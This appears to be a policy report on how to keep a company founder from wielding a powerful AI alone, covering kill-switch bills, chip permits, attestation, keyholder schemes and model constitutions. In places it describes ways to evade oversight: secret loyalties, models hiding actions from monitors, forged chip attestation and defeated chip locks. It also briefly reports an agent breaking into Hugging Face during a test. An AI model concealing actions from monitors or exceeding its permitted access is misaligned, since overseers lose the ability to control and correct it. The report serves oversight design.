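### Training by volunteers

Slow home internet connections make it hard for volunteers to train a large model together. Chips in a data center constantly exchange their adjustments to the weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years. Developers get around this by having each machine work alone for a while and then send a compressed summary of its changes.

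In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 72-billion-parameter model. Each participant's machines took 30 training steps before exchanging results, and compression made the messages more than 146 times smaller. The model scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. But few volunteers could have joined, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, puts the number of participants at about 20.

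People have trained smaller models on ordinary computers. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, mostly using consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a larger model that developers split into 16 parts so that no machine had to hold all of it. They used 48 chips in five American data centers and stopped after about two days because of the cost.

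A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. For the 72-billion-parameter model, this is 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12), or about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, the largest known run on its list.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | How many times more Grok 4 used |
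|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (the *Agora* model) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | about 19,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 1,000 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | about 760,000 |

Orion has the most parameters but used the least computation, so it was a test of the method, not a finished model. The gap is probably larger than the table shows, because companies have trained newer models since Grok 4 came out in July 2025.

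Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, and frontier runs 5-fold. If both trends lasted, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers will gather enough chips this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, a 25th of what was needed to train Grok 4. The Bitcoin network is a more optimistic comparison because its equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a frontier run, but Bitcoin pays people to take part.

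A training run with many participants can also have someone in charge. For Covenant-72B, a validator program determined whose contributions counted, and participants exchanged results through storage run by the American company Cloudflare. A court could have given orders to Cloudflare or the people running the validator. Covenant AI, the company behind the model, later left Bittensor, the cryptocurrency network it had used. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Covenant's founder calls the promise that nobody controls Bittensor "a lie" and accuses its co-founder Jacob Steeves of asserting his authority over the project. According to index.vn's *Covenant AI exits Bittensor over governance concerns, TAO falls 18%*, Steeves denied taking away Covenant's moderation rights but said he had temporarily stopped the team from deleting posts.

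### Weights that anyone can download

A founder's company could train the AI in its own data centers, without volunteers, and then publish the weights, after which nobody could recall them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people had already made copies.

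Officials could order large data centers to stop running a published model, which would limit how much work the model could do, but they probably couldn't find every copy on private computers. Many people outside the leading labs also have the chips to run a large model. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

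Strangers could also improve the model by training it further. In one common method, the model attempts many problems and learns from its best answers. Separate machines can generate these attempts without constantly exchanging data. The company Prime Intellect used this method on more than 800 computers to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

### What the Fifth Circuit decided about Tornado Cash

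An American appeals court has already considered what the government can do about software that nobody can alter. The case involved Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace it. The service uses smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of computers. Its developers had made some of these programs impossible for anyone, including themselves, to change or remove.

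The US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash in 2022, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued, and on November 26, 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury. The Treasury had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the sanctions were lawful only if Tornado Cash's programs counted as "property". Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the court ruled the unalterable programs weren't property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The judges also noted that the sanctions hadn't stopped the programs and that the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

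The court interpreted one statute and left any gap for Congress to fill, so its ruling did not put such software beyond the law. The ruling binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit and left in place the sanctions on programs that someone could still modify, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024). Prosecutors can still charge the people involved. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, who helped create Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

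The Fifth Circuit includes Texas, so the decision binds federal courts in SpaceX's home state. It would do little to protect an AI running on SpaceX's computers, because those computers are plainly property. Even a published model does nothing until somebody runs it, and a judge can order the computer's owner to stop running it. A blockchain is harder to stop because thousands of computers repeat the same work, but repeating a frontier model's work thousands of times would be extremely expensive.

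### Losing control by spreading copies

The Tornado Cash case also illustrates how a founder would have to give up their own control of a system to put it beyond a court's reach. The developers could make a program unalterable, but they couldn't undo that step. Afterward, the court said, "no one can reclaim control over it" (quoted in Money Laundering News, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts*, 2024). If the developers had kept a way to change the program, a court could have ordered them to use it.

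If a founder published an AI's weights, the model would become almost impossible to shut down everywhere, but rivals, governments and the founder's critics would have it too. They could study it, retrain it and use it to defend themselves. The founder would lose the exclusive access that the fictional Dr. Reeves relied on.

The founder might keep some advantages. The company could publish an old model and keep a better one to itself, or it could run far more copies than anyone else. It could also give the published version a secret loyalty to the founder. But the founder couldn't correct that loyalty later, and any of the thousands of people with a copy might find it or train it away.

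A founder could also threaten to publish the weights if officials tried to shut the system down. The founder would keep exclusive control as long as nobody tested the threat. The threat would be strongest if the model could help people build weapons or attack computer networks. But if officials mainly feared the founder's power, they might decide that a model everyone had was less dangerous than one that only the founder controlled.

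## Laws and hardware that would guarantee a way to shut AI down

Officials would be in a stronger position against such a founder if they already had a way to stop the AI before the dispute began. In 2026 lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed requiring companies to keep one ready. Engineers have also designed chips that would stop working unless someone outside the company kept renewing their permission to run. These ideas differ mainly in who would control the shutdown.

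### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), no law required AI developers to be able to stop their own models, and the sponsors complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic in June. The sponsor's July 13 draft, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sets out the bill's details.

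The draft bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill only if it operates such a system, offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

Read literally, the revenue test exempts the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, the bill could not have applied to Fable 5 before 2027. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

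A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. For example, a hospital that relied on the model might be able to keep working with an earlier version, but not after a sudden shutdown.

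The secretary could order a company to act after any of these incidents:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
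- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

The company would have 15 days to report any incident it learned of, not counting those during structured testing. The secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would check that it had, for example by inspecting the site. Preserving the weights would let investigators study the model, but it would also let someone at the company restart it.

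The draft bill would let the secretary give an emergency order only after deciding that an incident had already occurred. That is narrower than the power described by Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He praised the bill for letting the government act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

The bill might have missed both cases its sponsors cite. In one, researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the public accounts describe none of the four incidents. In the other, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. Officials could argue that a test is no longer structured once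 the AI is inside another company's computers, but the unreleased model would still be a problem for them.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours. It would have to obey in the meantime, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The draft sets no expiration date for orders.

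At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A founder who uses the system as intended

Lieu and Moran wrote their bill mainly for AI that escapes its makers' control, but a founder's AI might be dangerous because it does exactly what the founder wants.

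Neither of those clauses would let the secretary step in if the founder of a covered company told its model to break into a rival's computers and the attack cost the rival $200 million. The model would be pursuing the goal its operator gave it, so there would be no loss of control. The damage would be large enough to count, but the operator would have intended it.

The draft's clause on concealment doesn't require the concealment to be unintended, so it would seem to apply if the founder ordered the model to carry out an attack and hide it from the company's monitoring software. It could apply to a secret loyalty for the same reason. The loss-of-control clause is less clear about secret loyalties, because the draft doesn't specify whether one party's intention is enough to exempt a system. If an army used a model that secretly served its developer's founder, the developer would have intended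 the model's goal, but the army, as operator, would not have.

The clause on interfering with "a lawful instruction to shut down" closes more of the gap. If a judge ordered the company to stop the attack and the founder changed the passwords so that the engineers couldn't obey, that would seem to count as interference, whatever the model was designed to do. The secretary could then issue an emergency order and send inspectors.

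But someone else would first have to give a lawful instruction under another law, because the secretary's own power begins only after an incident. An instruction from the company's directors might count too, although at SpaceX Musk could replace most directors who gave one. The founder might also ignore an instruction and argue that doing so isn't interfering with it.

These clauses apply only if the bill covers the company. A company whose founder kept its best model for internal research and never sold access would meet neither the outside-customer test nor the revenue test. The secretary could try to widen the definition, and the bill does mention companies whose work could advance AI in areas such as cybersecurity. But the company would probably argue in court that the power to "update" the definition doesn't let an official remove tests that Congress wrote. The secretary has no similar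 power to update the list of incidents.

Congress could fix most of this by covering internal use and adding serious, deliberate crimes committed with an AI system to the list of incidents. That would also give much more discretion to the secretary, who would have to decide what counted as a crime before any trial.

### What $20 million a day would buy

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Over a year, $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion, or about 39% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion.

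SpaceX has grown quickly since then, though. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $14.5 billion, judging by its largest customer's share. The maximum fine for that quarter's 92 days would have been $1.84 billion, or about 13% of revenue. The company was worth almost $1.8 trillion at the expected offering price, so a full year of fines would have cost about 0.4% of its value. A founder who thought the AI would soon be worth far more than the fines might choose to pay them.

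A judge can impose harsher penalties, such as the doubling fine Twitter faced in 2023, which would have passed $20 million a day on the tenth day. The draft bill lets the secretary refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for an order, and a founder who disobeyed the court could go to jail. The bill itself contains no prison terms, so its fine may matter less against a very rich founder than the option of going to court.

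### Britain's proposed power over data centers

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed a different approach in June 2026. Sobel told the House of Commons that there was "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous data center (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). The campaign group ControlAI helped with the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

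*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have allowed regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system it runs. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a breach or failure of important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

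The amendment would apply to harm by "autonomous or non-autonomous means", so it would cover an attack whether or not a founder had ordered it. If an operator broke the rules, officials could close the building or turn off the machines without the company's engineers. Data centers would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Lieu and Moran's draft doesn't require exercises, so a company that has never rehearsed a shutdown might not discover that its switch doesn't work until an emergency.

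The minister would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials went in themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

The amendment shares one weakness with the American bill, because it covers only AI available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A founder's private research model and a political campaign that never damaged a computer network would probably both fall outside it.

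Sobel's amendment didn't become law. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments the Commons voted on before passing the bill on June 16, and Sobel's wasn't among them. The Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

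In September the British government rejected the idea of a kill switch. A spokesperson told the BBC that cutting off British users wouldn't stop people in other countries from building or misusing the models, in a report quoted by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good objection for models running in Texas or in orbit, but closing a data center in London, where most British data centers are, would stop the copies running there.

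The UK government tabled its own amendment on October 19 to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece, that the amendment would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. These powers could help officials find a dangerous system, but officials would still need a way to stop it.

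### Chips that prove where they are or what they run

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a chip feature that lets an outside party verify or limit how someone uses the chip. The simplest kind checks the chip's location. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

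Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's answer to a server comes back in 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five going each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

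By December 2025 Nvidia had developed software that estimates where its chips are, for customers who choose to install it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. The bill is mainly meant to catch smugglers. It might not cover chips in orbital data centers, because US export rules don't treat launching something into space as an export.

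Location also isn't what officials most need to know about a satellite, which anyone with a good radar can track. They need to know what it is computing. For this, engineers use remote attestation:

1. Before the chip runs a program or a set of weights, it calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key and sends it to an inspector.
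3. The inspector compares it with the fingerprints of approved files.

Some Nvidia chips already produce proofs that let customers check that a cloud company hasn't tampered with their software. But in 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal secret keys and forge these proofs. A founder who owns the servers would have that access.

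Even a genuine fingerprint identifies only the model file. It would be the same whether a founder used an approved model to plan a coup or a student used it for homework. An inspector could learn more by reading the instructions people gave the model, but would then also see every customer's secrets.

### Chips that need permission to keep working

Another kind of mechanism would make a chip stop unless an outside authority regularly renewed its permit. A permit could work like this:

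1. The manufacturer builds the authority's public key into the chip, which lets the chip recognize the authority's signature but not forge it.
2. The chip generates a new random number and sends it to the authority.
3. The authority signs a permit containing that number and a limit on how much the chip may compute.
4. The chip checks the signature and counts its operations.
5. When the chip reaches the limit, it stops or slows down until a new permit arrives.

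The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old permit. The chip counts operations instead of time because the owner might reset a clock. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would do about 6 × 10^20 in a week, so that could be the limit for a weekly permit. If the owner ran the chip at half speed, the permit would last two weeks.

If chips need a permit to run, officials can stop them remotely by refusing to sign new permits. If chips received weekly permits on different days and ran at full speed, about half would stop within three and a half days and all of them within a week. By comparison, a launch ban would leave a new fleet of satellites with about 91% of its computing power after a year. A week is still too long if an AI is attacking hospitals, but with daily permits, a one-day failure at the authority could stop every chip that depended on it. Designers could combine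 a long permit with an immediate stop command, and rely on the permit only if the command failed.

Parts of this technology already exist in Intel server processors sold with features that stay off until the customer buys a license. But a founder might spend billions to defeat a lock on a frontier AI system, while a customer who bypasses Intel's lock saves only a little money. An engineer could try to disable the counter, copy the authority's key or trick the chip into skipping the check. One design from 2025 would repeat the lock thousands of times across each chip, so that disabling one copy would achieve little. Engineers would have to add the locks to new chips at the factory. An update could give some older chips a weaker software version, but the owner might be able to remove it.

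Nvidia has argued publicly against building kill switches into chips, because hackers and hostile governments could use them too. Foreign customers may also refuse to buy chips that Washington could turn off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. If customers turned to suppliers whose chips had no kill switches, the authority holding the switches would control fewer of the world's chips.

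### Conditions before launch

Leicht argues that a law passed after the satellites are in orbit would come too late, because nobody could install an off switch on them. He suggests that a cautious government might even require a dead man's switch, which would shut the AI system down if it lost contact with Earth, so that it could not cut itself off and keep improving itself.

Many spacecraft already have something similar, a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft follows a preset routine, such as trying its backup radio. A switch for an orbital data center could shut off the AI chips instead.

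Leicht's switch would not stop a founder if any contact with Earth could reset it. The founder could keep the timer from running out by sending signals from a hidden dish. The reset signal would have to come from whoever was authorized to stop the system, in practice as a signed permit. The company also couldn't be allowed to replace the authority's key in a software update.

An enemy could try to shut down the whole fleet by jamming the permits. But a permit is a very short message, and the authority could send it repeatedly during the week a satellite would have to receive one. Suppose jamming blocked 80% of attempts, roughly what Iran achieved against Starlink at first. If each attempt were independent, a satellite would miss 20 in a row only 1.2% of the time (0.8^20). Jamming that lasted longer and blocked every attempt would be more dangerous.

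The switch should stop the AI chips but leave the flight computer on, because thousands of large satellites that could no longer steer around debris would endanger everyone else in orbit.

Orbit gives inspectors one advantage, because nobody can easily open a satellite after launch and attach a device to steal its keys. The founder's engineers would have to tamper with it on the ground, so inspectors could check the chips, seal them and watch the satellite until launch. For a one-gigawatt fleet of about 7,500 satellites, they might need to inspect only a sample.

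American launch rules set a precedent by generally requiring a way to destroy a large rocket that veers off course and threatens the public. When the first full Starship went out of control in April 2023, its destruct system took about 40 seconds to break up the rocket, by Musk's estimate. SpaceX had to improve the system before Starship could fly again. Regulators should expect that a kill switch for satellites may not work as planned either, and could test it on a few satellites before allowing the rest to launch.

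Nothing published about SpaceX's Starmind license requires a shutdown switch. The government would have the most influence now, while the system is still a plan and SpaceX buys its AI chips from Nvidia. If SpaceX later made its own chips, it would design any lock built into them, despite having the most to lose from one.

### Who should hold the switch

Whoever controlled the permits for every advanced chip could threaten any AI company, and perhaps any business that relied on an AI company. A president could use the permits to shut down a critic's AI while leaving a loyal founder's running. This is why Leicht wants the government to decide before a crisis who controls remote oversight.

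Cryptographers can divide a signing key so that it works only when several people take part. The organization that coordinates the internet's address system protects its master key in a similar way. At each of its two sites, at least three of seven trusted volunteers must attend before staff can use the key. The method works but can be slow. In February 2020, a signing ceremony was delayed for days because a safe wouldn't open.

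Requiring more people to approve a shutdown makes a wrongful one less likely but a necessary one harder. Suppose there are five keyholders, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of approving an unjustified shutdown and a 10% chance of refusing a justified one.

| Keyholders who must agree | Chance of approving an unjustified shutdown | Chance of blocking a justified one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
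| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With a single keyholder, both chances would be 10%, so three out of five is much better. But this is true only if the keyholders are independent. If a president could dismiss three of them, the president would in effect control the switch alone. Keyholders could instead come from different branches of government and serve fixed terms. A company's founder could hold one key, but should not be able to block the others.

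Under a permit system, the chips stop unless the keyholders renew their permit. If *m* of *n* keyholders must sign each renewal, then *n* − *m* + 1 of them can cause a shutdown by refusing. That means three refusals if three of five must sign, but only two if four of five must sign. Requiring four signatures therefore makes it easier to stop a dangerous system, but also easier for two corrupt officials to blackmail a company.

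Any committee will sometimes act too slowly in an emergency, so one official could have the power to pause a system for 48 hours. The pause would end automatically unless three keyholders and a judge approved an extension. It would keep a founder from using the system to do a lot of damage while judges argued. Repeated pauses would need a limit, or the official could keep a company closed two days at a time.

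A switch is also safer if it can only stop the chips. If the people controlling it could also read customers' data, alter the weights or choose who used the model, they would gain much of the power they were supposed to take from the founder. Lieu and Moran's draft comes close to giving the government a say over who uses the model, because it would require companies to be able to suspend any user whom the secretary identified as likely to break the law or even the company's terms of service. The draft doesn't clearly let the secretary order a suspension when no incident has occurred, but a future government might try to.

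The military would probably ask for an exemption, since no army wants judges or foreign officials to be able to turn off its AI during a war. But an exemption would leave a president's AI without the restraint that applied to everyone else's. One compromise could be a separate set of keyholders for military AI, with security clearances and some of them chosen by Congress.

Other countries would also have reason to want keys. Without one, Germany would depend on American officials to stop an American satellite from attacking German hospitals. The United States is unlikely to let Germany turn off American satellites on its own, but it might accept a German keyholder whose vote counted only alongside American ones. Germany could then help start a shutdown but not force one.

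## Dividing control before a crisis: boards, audits, access and model rules

A shutdown switch would limit the damage after a founder gained sole control of a powerful AI. Investors, employees, auditors and governments could also try to prevent anyone from gaining that much control. Most ways of doing this depend on the founder's cooperation at some point, so they are easiest to introduce while the founder still needs money, staff or a government's permission.

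### Extra votes that expire

In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX to end its shares with ten votes each within a limited period. The council generally recommends a limit of seven years after a company goes public, unless each class of shareholders votes to extend the arrangement. SpaceX's filing included no expiry date for these shares. The council also wants independent directors to hold at least two-thirds of board seats.

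With a seven-year limit, Musk's extra votes would end in June 2033. He would still have about 6.07 billion of 13.58 billion votes, or 45%, based on the October share count and excluding his options. Many shareholders never vote, and if fewer than about 81% of the other shares were voted, he would have more votes than everyone else combined. More importantly, Class B holders could no longer block his dismissal, so directors could dismiss him in an emergency, even if he elected a friendlier board a few months later.

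SpaceX would have to amend its charter to add an expiry date, and Musk has the votes to block the amendment. The council has asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require expiry dates, but only for newly listed companies, and it has drafted a federal bill to do the same. A founder with enough private money could avoid such rules by never listing the company.

### Trustees and attorneys general

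A company can also let independent trustees choose directors, as Anthropic does. If the company ignored their choices, the trustees could go to court. But a founder with most of the votes could abolish the trustees' role unless the charter required their consent.

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a hospital harmed by the company's AI could not sue on that basis. A founder can also drop the status. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024.

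The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more influence over OpenAI because state attorneys general oversee charities. OpenAI had started as one and wanted to restructure without a court fight. In October 2025 it accepted several conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' returns.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop the release of a model.
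- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The attorneys general could take OpenAI to court if it broke these promises. The power to stop a release would be less useful against a model that OpenAI used only for its own research. SpaceX has never been a charity, so no attorney general has the same power over it. A state could demand similar conditions in return for tax breaks or land, but a founder could look for a state that demanded less.

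### Employees who report, and changes that need two people

Directors and attorneys general may be unable to act on a danger until an employee tells them about it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal officials or their own managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally.

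The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they reasonably believe that the company has violated the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An AI that helped a company's founder take over a government might not meet that definition. California's general whistleblower law would still protect an employee who reported a suspected crime to the authorities.

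Texas gives SpaceX's employees less protection. Its whistleblower act covers only public employees. A private employer there can't fire someone solely for refusing to commit a crime, but no general state law protects a private-sector employee who reports one.

Federal law fills part of this gap. Since SpaceX went public, its staff have had the protection that employees of listed companies get when they report securities fraud. If SpaceX sold the Pentagon an AI with a secret loyalty, an engineer could also sue under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, and typically keep 15% to 30% of any money recovered. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

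A determined founder might fire the employee anyway and fight the case for years. In 2022 SpaceX fired several employees involved in an open letter criticizing Musk's public behavior. When the National Labor Relations Board accused the company of firing them illegally, SpaceX argued in court that the labor board's structure was unconstitutional. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit kept the labor board's case on hold.

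A company could also prevent any one person from altering a model alone. Davidson and colleagues suggest having several people review all the code used to develop a model. Separate teams would write the rules for the model's behavior, turn them into training data and train the model. Someone who wanted to add a secret loyalty would then need accomplices. The company would also store the finished model's fingerprint in several safe places, so that others could check whether the weights had changed. This check wouldn't reveal a loyalty added before the company took the fingerprint.

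After the unauthorized change to Grok in May 2025, xAI promised new checks to stop employees from changing Grok's instructions without review, and it began publishing those instructions. These measures could catch a rogue employee, but they are weaker against a founder who can order the reviewers to approve a change.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for lawmakers, calls for security against threats from inside a company as well as outside. California already requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes, including changes by insiders. But if the founder decides who has authorization, the founder's own changes always count as authorized. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what SpaceX took in every nine minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

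Both kinds of protection also depend on the company still having employees. Davidson and colleagues recommend that human teams keep control of the separate stages even after AI could do all the work. A founder could easily argue against this, because it would slow the company down.

### Rules that a model should follow against its maker

If AI did replace the employees, the AI itself would have to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power. Anthropic trains its model Claude using a published constitution that describes how Claude should behave. The January 2026 version tells Claude never to help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, and to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have historically needed. It tells Claude to judge whether someone is gaining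 power legitimately by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In a 2025 version, OpenAI promised not to allow uses of its models that undermine people's autonomy or their participation in civic life. In October 2026 it reorganized the document around five values. The foundational value is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and another is human agency.

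In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose tying models to the law instead of to a company's own rules. This has an advantage over a constitution written by the company, because the company can't rewrite the criminal code to suit its founder. They want AI agents to refuse illegal orders much as a conscientious employee would, and think this matters most for agents that do government work. They warn about "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to their owner and willing to break the law.

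But a founder can do a lot of harm legally. Davidson and colleagues point out that building a secret loyalty into a model may not be illegal, so developers would need a separate rule against it. They also find it unclear what a model should do when two sides in a constitutional crisis make contradictory claims about the law. A president with a loyal legislature could also change the law first.

No rule in these documents can stop a founder who controls a model's training, because the founder could respond to a refusal by retraining the model until it obeyed. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown by deception or sabotage, even when Claude refuses to help. This is reasonable, because a model that fought its developers whenever it judged them illegitimate could be dangerous if its judgment was wrong. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access Claude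 models, but not some models the company trains for special purposes.

A founder could also divide a plan into harmless-looking tasks. Davidson and colleagues note that some steps toward a coup look like ordinary lobbying, and that the pattern might show only across many conversations. They therefore propose that companies log and review how insiders use the models. They also propose that the AI alert independent outsiders if anyone asks it for help with a coup.

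These rules could still stop someone who hadn't yet decided to seize power. Davidson and colleagues imagine a leader who considers a coup only after an unrestricted AI suggests one and offers a plan with plausible deniability. If the company had never built an unrestricted version, the leader might never have considered it. Employees and journalists can also compare the company's behavior with published rules, and a founder who suddenly deleted the rule against coups would attract attention.

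Customers can also write model rules into contracts. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that governments couldn't change an AI supplier's terms on their own. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested this the next year. Anthropic kept its limits on military use, but they didn't apply across the military, because the Pentagon could buy from companies with fewer objections.

### Auditors inside the company

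Outsiders can't tell from a published rule whether a company trained its model to follow that rule. Auditors who only question a model can miss a hidden loyalty, so Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to see the model's inner workings and training data. Ideally the auditors would also see the training code, its change history, and logs of the AI systems that helped write it. If a company refused, its own staff could do the deepest checks while outsiders did more limited ones, though a founder could pressure the staff.

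Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test a finished model shortly before release are too late to catch some of the worst risks. By then, a misaligned model could have run without permission inside the company or tampered with its successor. The same reasoning applies to a founder who uses a model internally for months before releasing it. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument.

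In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's published conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

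Gyges (2026) argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR would not be one because it was too small, its staff had close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR. The last objection is the most serious if a company's founder is hostile. Six people might well notice that a chief executive had a private, unmonitored model, but the chief executive could dismiss them the same day, though their sudden departure would at least warn the public.

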